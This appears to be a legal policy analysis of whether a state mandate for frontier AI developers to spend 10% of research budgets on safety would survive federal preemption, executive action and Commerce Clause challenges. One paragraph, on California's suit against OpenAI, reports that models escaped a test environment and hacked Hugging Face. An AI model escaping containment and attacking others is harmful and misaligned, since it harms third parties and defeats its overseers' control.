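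The top tier covers companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in development spending over the same period. They must hire a federally licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether their safety measures are adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The hypothetical developer with a $10 billion yearly research budget would meet the spending threshold within about a year. The bill does not require any developer to spend a minimum share on safety research.

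Section 9 deals with state law. It would forbid states to adopt or enforce any law that imposes "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three subject areas:

- Risk transparency, which covers a developer's disclosures to a state, the public or anyone else about its practices for managing catastrophic risk, its test results, or features of its models that bear on that risk.
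- Third-party auditing, which covers any assessment or certification, by someone other than the developer, of its work on catastrophic risk or its compliance with requirements meant to reduce that risk.
- Incident reporting, which covers reports to government bodies about safety incidents and other events that bear on a model's potential for catastrophic harm.

This is much narrower than the June clause. According to the sponsors' announcement on Capitol Releases, they spent seven weeks reworking the draft, partly to narrow its preemption of state law. The announcement quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called the result "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he still saw flaws. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* was less favourable and criticised the lack of any whistleblower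 channel.

### Does a research floor fall within the three areas?

The first argument for the floor is that each of the three areas concerns information passing from a developer to the public, an auditor or a government. A company that moves $700 million into safety research has not disclosed, audited or reported anything by doing so. The bill's definition is also a closed list, so a court could not easily add research spending as a fourth area.

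The bill's history supports the same conclusion. In June the sponsors proposed to preempt state laws on AI development, which would have covered research, but in July they replaced that wording with three specific functions. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the new clause "matches preemption to the governance functions the Act occupies". The Act would not regulate how developers divide their research budgets, so on the sponsors' account it would not preempt a state minimum for safety research.

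A developer would argue that Section 9 covers a spending floor because it covers obligations "with respect to" risk transparency. The information in that area includes the "practices" that a developer uses to mitigate catastrophic risk, and safety research is plausibly such a practice. The developer could add that no one can enforce a floor without disclosure, so a spending duty and a disclosure duty are in effect one obligation.

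This argument is flawed because the area covers the disclosure of practices, not the practices themselves. The Supreme Court gave weight to similar words in *Dan's City Used Cars v. Pelkey* (2013). The federal statute in that case preempted state laws related to motor carriers' services "with respect to the transportation of property", and the Court held that this phrase considerably narrowed the preemption. A court that followed this approach would ask whether the floor itself regulates disclosure, auditing or reporting, and the duty to spend regulates none of these.

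The developer might have a stronger argument under one of the exceptions. Section 9 lets states keep regulating the use and deployment of AI, provided that they impose no substantive obligations on developers regarding "model development, training, evaluation, or release". This proviso limits only the exception it belongs to, though read alone it looks like a general ban on state rules for development. A law outside the three areas needs no exception, so the proviso shouldn't affect it. If a court did place the example floor inside those areas, no exception would protect it, because it targets AI developers and concerns neither minors nor the state's own purchases.

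The bill also does not define "new", which could mean any duty beyond those in the federal act, or only duties that a state creates after the act becomes law. On the second reading, a floor adopted before then would survive even if it fell within the three areas. The sponsors' summary makes the first reading more likely, because it describes the clause as "aimed at" the existing laws of California, New York and Illinois. But a summary does not bind a court, and the second reading gives a state some reason to adopt a floor before Congress acts.

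### The floor would probably lose its accounts and audits

The itemised account and the auditor's certificate in California's hypothetical amendment are much more exposed to Section 9 than the duty to spend.

The account is a disclosure to a state. Its list of safety research would describe what the developer does to reduce catastrophic risk, which seems to fall within risk transparency. The state could argue that a sum of money is not a "practice", but an itemised account would have to list what the money paid for.

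The certificate has almost no defence, because Section 9 expressly covers outside verification of a developer's compliance with "any requirement" on AI development that relates to mitigating catastrophic risks. A research floor of this kind is such a requirement, and the auditor would verify compliance with it.

That passage offers some support for the spending duty itself. It distinguishes a requirement to reduce catastrophic risk from an outsider's check that the developer has met it, and places only the check in the preempted area. Congress could have included the requirement in the same sentence if it had wanted to displace that too. A developer could answer that the passage refers only to federal requirements, but the words "any requirement" are not limited in that way.

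The likely result is that California could enact a floor but would struggle to enforce it. Its Attorney General might still demand financial records under investigative powers that apply to every business, because Section 9 preserves generally applicable laws. But the Attorney General would need a reason to suspect a particular developer, and would have to work out its safety share from accounts the company had prepared for other purposes. An itemised account due each April would instead let the state check every developer every year.

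If California's amendment combined the spending duty, the account and the certificate in one sentence, a court might strike down all three together. If the amendment put them in separate provisions and included a severability clause, the spending duty could survive even if the other two were struck down. The duty could also still rely on SB 53's definitions, which Section 9 would not affect because definitions impose no obligations.

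The FRONTIER Act would strengthen another route to a safety share, a developer's own promise. A large developer would have to comply with its published framework, and state attorneys general who opted into the federal scheme could sue if it did not. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation, as in SB 53, but each day of a continuing violation would count as a separate violation. If a court treated a broken promise to spend 10% as a violation that continued all year, the penalty could reach $365 million, about half of what the hypothetical developer would save by staying at 3%. As under SB 53, though, the developer could delete the promise or never make it.

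### Could the floor obstruct the federal scheme?

A federal statute can preempt a state law that conflicts with it, even if the statute's express preemption clause does not cover that law. The leading example is *Geier v. American Honda* (2000). Federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of passenger restraint. The Supreme Court held that this choice preempted a state-law suit claiming that a car should have had an airbag, even though the express preemption clause did not cover the suit.

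A developer could make a similar argument against the example floor. Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed organisation would examine each of the largest developers and recommend corrections. Suppose it examined a developer that spent 4% of its research budget on safety and found its safeguards adequate. California would still require the developer to spend another 6% of that budget on safety, even though it had satisfied the federal assessor. The developer would also cite the sponsors' stated aims. In the announcement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters praised the bill for offering "clear, uniform transparency, and safety standards" instead of a fifty-state patchwork.

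In *Geier*, however, regulators had deliberately left the choice about airbags to manufacturers. The FRONTIER Act uses development spending only to decide which companies it covers, and its silence about how they should divide that spending is not a decision to let them choose. A developer can also comply with both the Act and a state floor, and more safety research would presumably help it reach an adequate level of risk mitigation.

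General statements about uniformity are also weak evidence. In *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019), the Supreme Court let Virginia ban uranium mining despite extensive federal regulation of nuclear safety. Three justices in the majority warned against displacing state laws based on purposes that Congress had not written into the statute. Here Congress would have specified how much uniformity it wanted by listing three areas. The obstacle argument would therefore probably fail under the bill as introduced, though judges have disagreed about this kind of preemption for decades and a developer would risk little by making the argument.

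This could change after enactment. The bill instructs a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to set minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks. If the Under Secretary considered requiring a safety share but decided in a formal rule that developers needed freedom to allocate their own resources, the case would look much more like *Geier*, because a state floor would go against a federal decision about research budgets.

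### No sunset and no severability clause

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), as introduced, sets no end date for its preemption, so states would have to wait until Congress repealed or amended the clause. The bill is easy to confuse with the June draft, which does set an end date. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Utah state representative Doug Fiefia criticised a three-year preemption in the "Frontier AI Act" at a December panel, saying "three years is a lifetime in AI". That three-year term is in the June draft.

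For a state that wants a research floor, the later FRONTIER Act is still better than the June draft. The June draft would have blocked the whole floor for three years, while the FRONTIER Act would block the reporting and auditing provisions indefinitely but let the state impose the spending duty immediately. The FRONTIER Act could be worse for a state that mainly wants transparency.

The bill also lacks a severability clause, which would matter if a court struck down the federal duties. Developers might, for example, challenge the disclosure duties as compelled speech. Courts usually preserve the valid parts of a statute even without such a clause, so Section 9's preemption could survive without the federal duties. States would then be unable to require developers to disclose risks, and no federal law would require it either. Without the federal duties, it would be harder to claim that a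 research floor obstructed them, but California still could not require accounts and audits. Congress could prevent this by providing that the preemption ends if the duties do.

### Would a floor count as "more protective"?

On November 19, Trahan published an outline that would turn Section 9 into a federal minimum. The federal act would preempt weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Trahan calls this "floor preemption". She had not released the full text by November 29.

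*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the rewrite of the bill would also require more incident reporting, along with disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was prepared to go ahead without him. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, two Democrats and a Republican, released an outline of another bill the same month.

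How much the rewrite helped a research floor would depend on what "more protective" means. The comparison is easy when both laws use the same unit. For example, federal law sets a minimum wage of $7.25 an hour and lets states set a higher one, such as $15. But the FRONTIER Act sets no minimum share for safety research, so California's 10% has no federal figure to be compared with.

A court could compare the laws provision by provision. The yearly account and the auditor's certificate would probably count as more protective, because they would add to the federal disclosures and audits. The duty to spend has no federal counterpart, so the court could treat it as more protective or as outside the clause, and it would survive either way.

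A second approach would be to ask whether the state law makes the public safer overall. California could argue that every federal duty would still apply, so a floor could only add protection. A developer would reply that its staff and money are limited, so to meet the quota it might move engineers away from guarding its model weights, work that protects the public but may not count as research. It could also argue that developers might relabel other work as safety research. California would then have to prove that more spending reduces risk, which nobody has yet been able to test.

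Who applies the test could matter as much as the test itself. Courts would probably start with the text and compare the state and federal duties. If Congress gave the decision to the Under Secretary, it would rest with an appointee of the Secretary of Commerce, in an administration that has opposed state rules for frontier developers. Congress could avoid much of this uncertainty by defining the phrase, as federal health privacy rules do when they list the ways a state law can be "more stringent". A definition that covered any state duty adding to a developer's obligations on catastrophic risk would protect a research floor without requiring the state to prove that the floor works.

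| Part of the example floor | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced | Trahan's November outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to spend 10% on safety research | Displaced for three years | Probably survives | Probably survives |
| Itemised account to the Attorney General | Displaced for three years | Probably displaced | Probably survives as more protective |
| Independent auditor's certificate | Displaced for three years | Almost certainly displaced | Probably survives as more protective |

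The rewrite would therefore matter most for enforcement. It would let California check the spending that the original bill would probably have let it require.

### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. Lau and colleagues put their majorities at no less than 259 to 173 in the House, with some seats undecided, and 56 to 44 in the Senate. So from January, a broad ban on state AI laws could pass only with substantial Democratic support, and the version of the FRONTIER Act that protects stricter state laws is the most likely to advance.

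That version would still face a Republican president. The White House has asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which is hard to reconcile with a law that lets every state go further. In February 2026 it told Utah legislators that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill on frontier developers, which would have required public safety plans and incident reports but no minimum spending. The president would have even more reason to oppose a statute that let states set research floors.

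If he vetoed it, Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him. If every member voted, that would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so the Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 Republican representatives. Before the bill could even reach him, the Senate would normally need 60 votes to end debate, four more than the Democrats have. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan interest in rules for frontier models but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain under divided government.

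H.R. 9925 will lapse unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends in early January, and if it lapses, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. In September, Obernolte told an industry audience that he hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November, and that the pieces of the original draft could be combined in time for a vote in December. The annual defence bill was another possible vehicle, as in 2025, but according to Lau and colleagues, the AI provisions that lawmakers were circulating for it in November concerned chip exports to China.

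The interest groups have not settled on a compromise either. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, said at the December panel that the real question was whether the country had "a harmonized national approach". He worried that states would define AI products differently. A federal minimum would not resolve that concern, because California and New York could each adopt a research floor with its own definition of safety research. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, proposed that Congress find the strongest state protections and match them in federal law. Under his approach, Congress might use a state's research floor as the basis for a national one.

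Fiefia wants states to keep control of children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, but he would have the federal government address catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which are the risks the example floor is meant to reduce. If other defenders of state AI laws agree with him, they might give up state rules on frontier research in exchange for keeping consumer and child protections.

Meanwhile, it has become politically easier for states to act. Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November, and Fiefia plans to bring back his bill in Utah's next session.

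## Can the president or a federal agency block a state floor without Congress?

The president cannot block a state research floor by executive order, and no federal agency appears to have that power either. Only valid federal law displaces state law, and an agency can make such law only where Congress has authorised it. The executive branch can still sue a state, try to withhold federal money, and leave developers unsure whether a state law will last. These methods can work without a court victory. Colorado replaced its main AI law in May 2026, about three weeks after the Justice Department joined a lawsuit against it and before any judge had ruled.

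### What the executive order can do by itself

President Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws on December 11, 2025, after Congress had twice failed to pass a ban on them. The order, the White House's *Executive Order 14365* (2025), argues that fifty sets of rules are hard to comply with, particularly for start-ups, that some state laws push companies to build "ideological bias" into their models, and that some regulate beyond the state's borders. A fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), adds that varying state laws create an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime".

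Only part of this applies to the example floor. Its revenue threshold exempts start-ups, and it sets no requirements for the content of a model's output. But it would affect research in other states, and a second state could adopt a different percentage.

Even if all three complaints were justified, the order would not displace a state law. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), which stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills, the Supreme Court held that a president's power to issue an order must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. The Court applied that principle to a state in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). It held that Texas did not have to obey President George W. Bush's instruction that state courts carry out an International Court of Justice ruling on the rights of Mexican prisoners.

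Executive Order 14365 cites no statute that lets the president set aside state AI laws. It says the administration "must act with the Congress" to create a national standard, and tells agencies to act "consistent with applicable law". ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) therefore advised companies that state AI laws remained enforceable unless a court or Congress intervened. A developer that ignored the example floor because of the order would have no defence in a California court.

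### Did the Commerce Department publish its list?

The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws that conflict with the president's policy. At a minimum, the list had to include laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs, and laws that may compel companies to disclose information in ways that violate the Constitution. The duty to spend 10% on safety research fits neither description, though a developer might argue that the floor's itemised yearly account is compelled disclosure. But the order does not define "onerous" or limit the list to those two kinds of law, and a law that costs one company $700 million a year would be an obvious candidate.

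It is unclear whether the Commerce Department ever published the list. S&P Global Market Intelligence (2026) reported that the department was expected to publish it by March 11. AI Law Wiki's *News Commerce Dept State AI Laws Assessment 2026* (2026) claims that the department did so that day and named California's SB 53, but no known Commerce document or news report supports the claim, so it deserves little weight.

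A listed law would stay in force, because the order gives the list no legal effect of its own. But the order's restriction on broadband money applies to states whose laws are listed, and the Federal Communications Commission's (FCC) deadline to consider a national disclosure standard runs from the date Commerce publishes the list.

### Lawsuits by the Justice Department

The order also created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department, with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws that conflict with the president's policy. The order's suggested grounds were that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt it. The Institute for Law & AI noted that the task force could also use any other legal basis the department came up with.

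Attorney General Pam Bondi announced the task force on January 9, 2026. In October, her successor, Todd Blanche, merged it into a new Super Intelligence Task Force, which took over its open matters and staff, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. Blanche's memorandum emphasises the misuse of AI by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters. The new task force's six duties include coordinating investigations and the department's civil lawsuits on AI, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The department can still sue over a research floor, but it no longer has a unit whose only job is to challenge state laws.

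Filing a lawsuit does not suspend a state law. To stop enforcement during the case, the Justice Department would have to persuade a judge that it was likely to win and that waiting would cause irreparable harm. A conflict with the president's policy would not be enough. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), the Supreme Court explained that the Constitution gives priority to federal laws, not to the enforcement priorities or preferences of federal officials.

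The preemption argument looks weak against the example floor, because no federal regulation appears to govern how AI developers divide their research budgets. The commerce argument is more serious, but developers could make it without the department's help. Federal lawyers would bring resources and publicity to such a case, but courts would apply the same constitutional tests.

### Colorado's retreat

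The Justice Department's intervention in Colorado is the clearest example so far of federal pressure on a state AI law. In 2024, Colorado passed SB 24-205, which covered AI systems used in important decisions, such as those about jobs, housing, loans and health care. It required companies that built or used these systems to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", which included outcomes that fell more heavily on a protected group, even unintentionally. The legislature later postponed the law until June 30, 2026.

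On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued Colorado's Attorney General, Phil Weiser (*xAI v. Weiser*). The company claimed that the law compelled speech, burdened interstate commerce, was too vague to follow and denied people equal protection. The Justice Department intervened on April 24, but only on the equal-protection claim. It argued that the law would push companies to treat people differently by race or sex to avoid unequal results. It also objected to an exemption for using AI to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination.

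The Justice Department may have chosen an equal protection claim because federal law makes it easy to join a lawsuit on that ground. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the Attorney General join a private lawsuit over the denial of equal protection on grounds such as race or sex, but it gives no similar right to join a company's lawsuit over its research budget.

Colorado replaced the law with SB 26-189 on May 14, so no court decided any of the claims. The new law measures discrimination by existing federal and state civil rights laws, according to *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026).

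The department's theory would not affect the example floor. Under the Fourteenth Amendment's Equal Protection Clause, courts closely examine laws that classify people by race or sex, but the floor classifies companies by computing power and revenue. A state needs only a rational reason for an economic rule like that, and it may start with the part of a problem it considers most urgent. California could argue that the largest developers build the most dangerous models and can best afford the research.

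Colorado's retreat therefore sets no precedent against a floor, and it is unclear how much the lawsuit contributed to it. Governor Jared Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the original law, and legislators had been trying to revise it for two years. A change was already likely, though the lawsuit may have affected its timing and content.

Colorado's retreat did not end the dispute. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that the state had already replaced its original AI law when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) criticised Colorado's legislation in July. The agency also objected to the revised law. A legislature that weakened a research floor to avoid a federal challenge might still face one.

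California has become more aggressive since then. In November 2026, its Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July attack in which the company's models escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta accused OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The lawsuit relies on a general law against unfair and fraudulent business practices, so it does not test whether a state can require a company to spend a set amount on research. But it suggests that California, at least, would defend a floor in court.

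### Could Washington withhold money?

The order's most direct financial threat concerns BEAD, the $42 billion federal broadband programme. The order directs the Commerce Department to make states with listed AI laws ineligible for BEAD's "non-deployment" funds, which pay for purposes other than building networks. It also directs every agency to consider attaching conditions to its discretionary grants. To meet those conditions, a state would have to refrain from enacting a conflicting AI law or, if it already had one, sign a binding agreement not to enforce it during the grant period.

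It is unclear which of these conditions agencies have put into effect, and no state is known to have lost federal money because of an AI law.

Congress may attach conditions to federal money, within limits. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5% of highway money from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. It said such conditions must be unambiguous and related to the purpose of the programme. Under *Pennhurst State School v. Halderman* (1981), the government cannot surprise states with new conditions after they have accepted the money. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Court held that a threat to take away all of a state's existing Medicaid funding was coercive.

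The executive branch can impose only those conditions on federal grants that Congress has authorised. The federal appeals court that covers California applied this rule in *City and County of San Francisco v. Trump* (2018). President Trump had ordered agencies to withhold grants from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration enforcement. The court ruled that he could not do so without authority from Congress.

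The BEAD statute does not mention state AI laws. The administration's best argument is that the statute lets the official who runs the programme approve additional uses of the money that serve the programme's goals. The order prepares for this argument by requiring the Commerce Department to explain how fragmented AI regulation threatens broadband projects and the growth of AI applications that need fast networks. But the power to approve uses of grant money does not obviously include the power to decide which other laws a recipient may have. A research floor's connection to broadband is especially weak, since how a San Francisco company divides its research budget has no apparent effect on laying cable in rural California. States also joined the programme years before the order, so they had no notice that AI laws could make them ineligible.

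Discretionary grants may give the administration more room to impose conditions, because Congress sometimes lets agencies choose their own criteria for awarding them. A court would have to examine each programme separately. If an agency lawfully offered California a three-year grant on condition that the state did not enforce the example floor, California could refuse the money and keep enforcing the law. If it accepted, the law would still require developers to spend the 10%, but the Attorney General could not collect penalties until the grant ended.

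Courts have stopped federal agencies from using money as leverage in other disputes. In September 2026, a federal court in Virginia issued a preliminary injunction in a case about access to a database of commercial drivers. It barred the administration from retaliating against the association of state motor vehicle administrators by cutting off more than $10 million, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026). The case is too different to predict how a court would rule on AI laws, but a state threatened with a funding cut might not have to wait years for protection.

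### Does the FTC's theory reach a research floor?

The FTC enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices. Executive Order 14365 directed the FTC to explain when that ban preempts state laws that require changes to the truthful outputs of AI models. The FTC issued a proposed policy statement on July 1, 2026, almost four months late. Its commissioners voted 2 to 0 to seek comments until July 31 (FTC, 2026). There is no known final version.

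The FTC says AI companies have promised, "explicitly and implicitly", to pursue their users' objectives as accurately as technology allows. A company that secretly steers its model toward another objective may therefore be deceiving its customers, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026). Honest errors do not count as deception, and a company can avoid liability by disclosing its aims prominently enough to change what users expect. Obeying a state law is no defence, according to Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026). The FTC concludes that a state law requiring hidden steering is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

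The example floor doesn't require any steering. A developer could meet it by spending the extra $700 million on testing whether its models can help design a pathogen, studying how they reach their answers, and improving the security of its experiments. None of this work would have to change any customer's answer, so the developer could comply with both the floor and Section 5.

Some safety research does eventually affect outputs, as when a developer's project produces a training method that makes its models refuse questions about pathogens. The FTC could then adapt an argument that Arnold & Porter expects it to make about Colorado, that a state law is an obstacle to federal policy if it makes hidden distortion more likely. But California would have required only the research, and the developer would have chosen to use the method. The developer could also tell customers about the refusals.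 Moriarty points out that under the FTC's own theory, companies may design a chatbot as they like, provided they do not mislead people about it.

A floor that also counted research on reducing bias, which the hypothetical amendment to SB 53 leaves out, would come closer to the subject the FTC has targeted. It still would not require developers to change their models, but opponents could argue more plausibly that the state was encouraging such changes.

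A final policy statement would also carry little legal weight, because it would explain how the FTC intends to use its powers without creating a binding rule. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to defer to the Food and Drug Administration's claim that its approval of drug labels preempted state lawsuits. A court would likewise decide for itself whether Section 5 conflicts with a research floor. Moriarty thinks the FTC barely argues for preemption and finds the statement more notable for expanding the agency's own authority over AI companies.

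### Could the FCC set a national disclosure standard?

The order directs the FCC, which regulates communications by wire and radio, to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The FCC's deadline depends on the Commerce Department's list, so the agency may not have to start yet.

Unlike a policy statement, a formal FCC rule can preempt state law, but only if Congress has given the agency power over the subject. The Supreme Court held in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986) that an agency cannot give itself this power. A federal appeals court applied the same principle in *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), when it struck down the agency's attempt to bar every state from regulating how internet providers treat online traffic. The FCC would need to show that Congress had authorised it to regulate AI developers. Their use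 of communications networks to reach customers would not establish this, since banks and newspapers use those networks too.

If it succeeded, its standard would threaten the floor's itemised account, much as the FRONTIER Act would, but not the duty to spend.

### Is a research floor a matter of foreign affairs?

The Constitution gives the president some independent power over foreign relations, and in rare cases this power can override state law without an act of Congress. The leading example is *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003). California had required insurers doing business in the state to disclose policies sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, so that Holocaust victims and their heirs could claim unpaid money. The federal government had meanwhile signed agreements with Germany and other countries to encourage voluntary settlements. The Supreme Court held, by five votes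 to four, that California's law interfered with that policy because it used compulsion where the president had consistently chosen a milder approach.

The administration could argue that a research floor interferes in a similar way. It agreed to AI talks with China in September 2026, the same month as the voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. A mandatory floor might weaken American companies during the talks, or give away a safety measure that the president could have offered in exchange for a Chinese one. It would also replace a voluntary arrangement with a compulsory one, which is what the Court criticised in *Garamendi*.

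The comparison fails on the main point, because the federal policy in *Garamendi* was expressed in agreements with foreign governments about the same insurance claims that California was regulating. The dialogue with China has produced no known commitment on how companies divide their research budgets. The White House accord is an agreement with American companies, so it has no more power to displace state law than any other domestic policy. The executive order that the president signed the same day is separate from the accord (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). It directs agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the text in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, but the new name does not make AI research a matter of diplomacy.

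Courts have also read *Garamendi* narrowly. In *Medellín*, the Supreme Court associated it with presidents' long practice, accepted by Congress, of settling legal claims against foreign governments and citizens. In 2020, a federal judge rejected the first Trump administration's argument that California's carbon market, which the state had linked with Quebec's, interfered with the president's climate diplomacy. Unlike that market, a research floor would not involve a foreign government.

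A future agreement could change this. If the United States and China agreed that each would require its developers to spend exactly 5% of their research budgets on safety, a company could argue that California's 10% requirement upset a negotiated balance. If the agreement set 5% only as a minimum, the state would have much more room to set a higher figure.

### The administration's best case is for legislation

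On March 20, 2026, the White House published the legislative framework it had promised in its order. In it, the White House asks Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, which it describes as inherently interstate, with consequences for national security and foreign policy. States could still enforce laws that apply to everyone, including laws that protect children, and decide where data centres are built and how they use AI themselves. A statute on these lines would almost certainly preempt the example floor, but the framework is only a recommendation and cannot preempt state law.

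Executive Order 14365 had required the drafters to exempt some subjects, including state purchasing of AI and "AI compute and data center infrastructure". A state might try to use the second exemption by measuring its floor in compute, but the phrase seems to refer to physical facilities. The purchasing exemption would be more useful if a state wrote its floor into its own contracts.

The framework's argument has some merit. A large developer has a single research budget, so California's 10% floor would affect its work in every state. If New York then adopted a 15% floor with a different definition of safety research, the developer would have to satisfy both, and legislators in two states would have reduced capability research for the whole country. Someone who believes the United States is in a close race with China could reasonably want Congress to make that decision.

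Critics of preemption also want Congress to act. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to require safety testing and incident reporting nationally while protecting states' authority to regulate AI, according to Crowell & Moring. Under their approach, a state could still set a floor on safety research spending.

The White House's request for legislation makes it harder to claim that the president already has the power he is asking Congress to use. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in his influential *Youngstown* opinion that a president has the most authority when Congress supports him and the least when he acts against its will. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote against the moratorium was not a law and did not forbid the president to oppose state AI rules, but he could not tell a court that Congress had authorised him to override a research floor.

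## May a state govern research that is done in other states?

A state may govern research within its own borders, and it can probably make a research floor a condition of selling AI models there. Its legal case would be much weaker if it imposed the floor on every company whose model its residents could reach. No court has ruled on a research floor, and judges disagree about how far one state may control business in another.

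The main limit is the dormant Commerce Clause, which applies even when Congress has done nothing. Courts have used three tests:

- The discrimination test asks whether a law favours local businesses over competitors from other states.
- The extraterritoriality test asks whether a law controls conduct wholly outside the state.
- Pike balancing asks whether an even-handed law places a burden on interstate commerce that is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits.

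### Would a floor favour local companies?

Courts almost always strike down laws that openly favour local businesses. In *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*, a panel discussion hosted by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the appellate lawyer Paul Mezzina gave two examples. New Jersey had closed its landfills to other states' rubbish, and Hawaii had given tax breaks only to liquor made from Hawaiian produce.

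The example floor applies the same thresholds and the same 10% to every developer, so it does not favor local companies over out-of-state ones. In California, local companies would bear much of the cost.

In New York or Illinois, most of the cost would probably fall on companies from other states, but that alone does not amount to discrimination. In *Exxon v. Governor of Maryland* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld Maryland's ban on oil producers running petrol stations in the state, even though Maryland had no oil producers of its own and the ban therefore affected only outsiders. New York would have a discrimination problem if it wrote an exemption that only New York developers could meet.

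A legislature is more likely to make a legal mistake by requiring developers to do the safety research in its state. Legislators might well want the hypothetical developer's extra $700 million to pay for local laboratories and jobs. But the Supreme Court has repeatedly struck down laws that force companies to do work locally. In *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), the case that gave Pike balancing its name, the Court struck down Arizona's order that a grower pack its Arizona cantaloupes in the state, although the grower could pack them more efficiently in California.

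A state might argue that the research must be nearby so that its officials can inspect it. Madison, Wisconsin, made a similar argument for a rule that milk sold as pasteurised had to come from a plant within five miles of the city centre. In *Dean Milk v. Madison* (1951), the Court rejected the rule because the city could protect its residents in other ways, such as charging distant dairies for inspections. A state can likewise check safety research by demanding records or sending an auditor.

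A milder preference for in-state research would also be risky. If California counted each dollar of safety research done in the state as two, it would be rewarding local work much as Hawaii did. The safest course is to count safety research equally wherever a developer does it. Under the market participant exception, a state has more freedom to favour its own laboratories when it pays for the research itself.

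### What the Supreme Court decided about pork

The leading case on extraterritoriality concerns California's Proposition 12, which about 63% of the state's voters approved in November 2018. It bans the sale in California of whole pork from cruelly confined breeding pigs or their immediate offspring, whichever state the pigs lived in. Confinement is cruel under the law if a pig cannot lie down, stand up, stretch its limbs or turn around freely.

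California imports almost all of its pork, so most of the cost fell on producers elsewhere. The National Pork Producers Council and the American Farm Bureau Federation sued. They estimated that compliance would raise farms' production costs by 9.2%, and said some processors would need expensive new equipment to keep compliant meat separate.

The two groups conceded that California treated its own farmers the same way, so they could not claim discrimination. They argued instead for an "almost per se" rule, a nearly automatic ban on state laws that have the practical effect of controlling commerce in other states.

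The Supreme Court rejected that rule in May 2023. Justice Neil Gorsuch (2023), in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, wrote that the producers had misread three older cases:

- In *Baldwin v. G.A.F. Seelig* (1935), New York had kept out milk from other states unless the farmers received New York's minimum price. Farmers with lower costs therefore could not compete by charging less.
- In *Brown-Forman v. New York State Liquor Authority* (1986), New York had made distillers promise that their prices in the state were no higher than their prices elsewhere.
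- In *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989), Connecticut had demanded a similar promise from out-of-state beer sellers about their prices in neighbouring states.

The Court had used broad language about "practical effect" in these cases. But according to Gorsuch, each state had lost because it was deliberately depriving outsiders of a competitive advantage.

Gorsuch also wrote that the producers' rule would have cast doubt on many and perhaps most state laws, because in a national market those laws change what people do in other states. State income taxes lead some companies to move, and environmental laws influence where they build factories.

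In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (opinions edited by Barnett and Blackman, 2023), the nine justices split over Pike balancing but agreed that a state law is not invalid merely because it affects conduct in other states. The ruling removes the simplest argument against the example floor, since a developer could not defeat California's 10% requirement just by proving that it would change research budgets in Seattle or Boston.

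### What the older cases still forbid

States still may not tie their local prices to prices in other states, but a research floor sets no prices.

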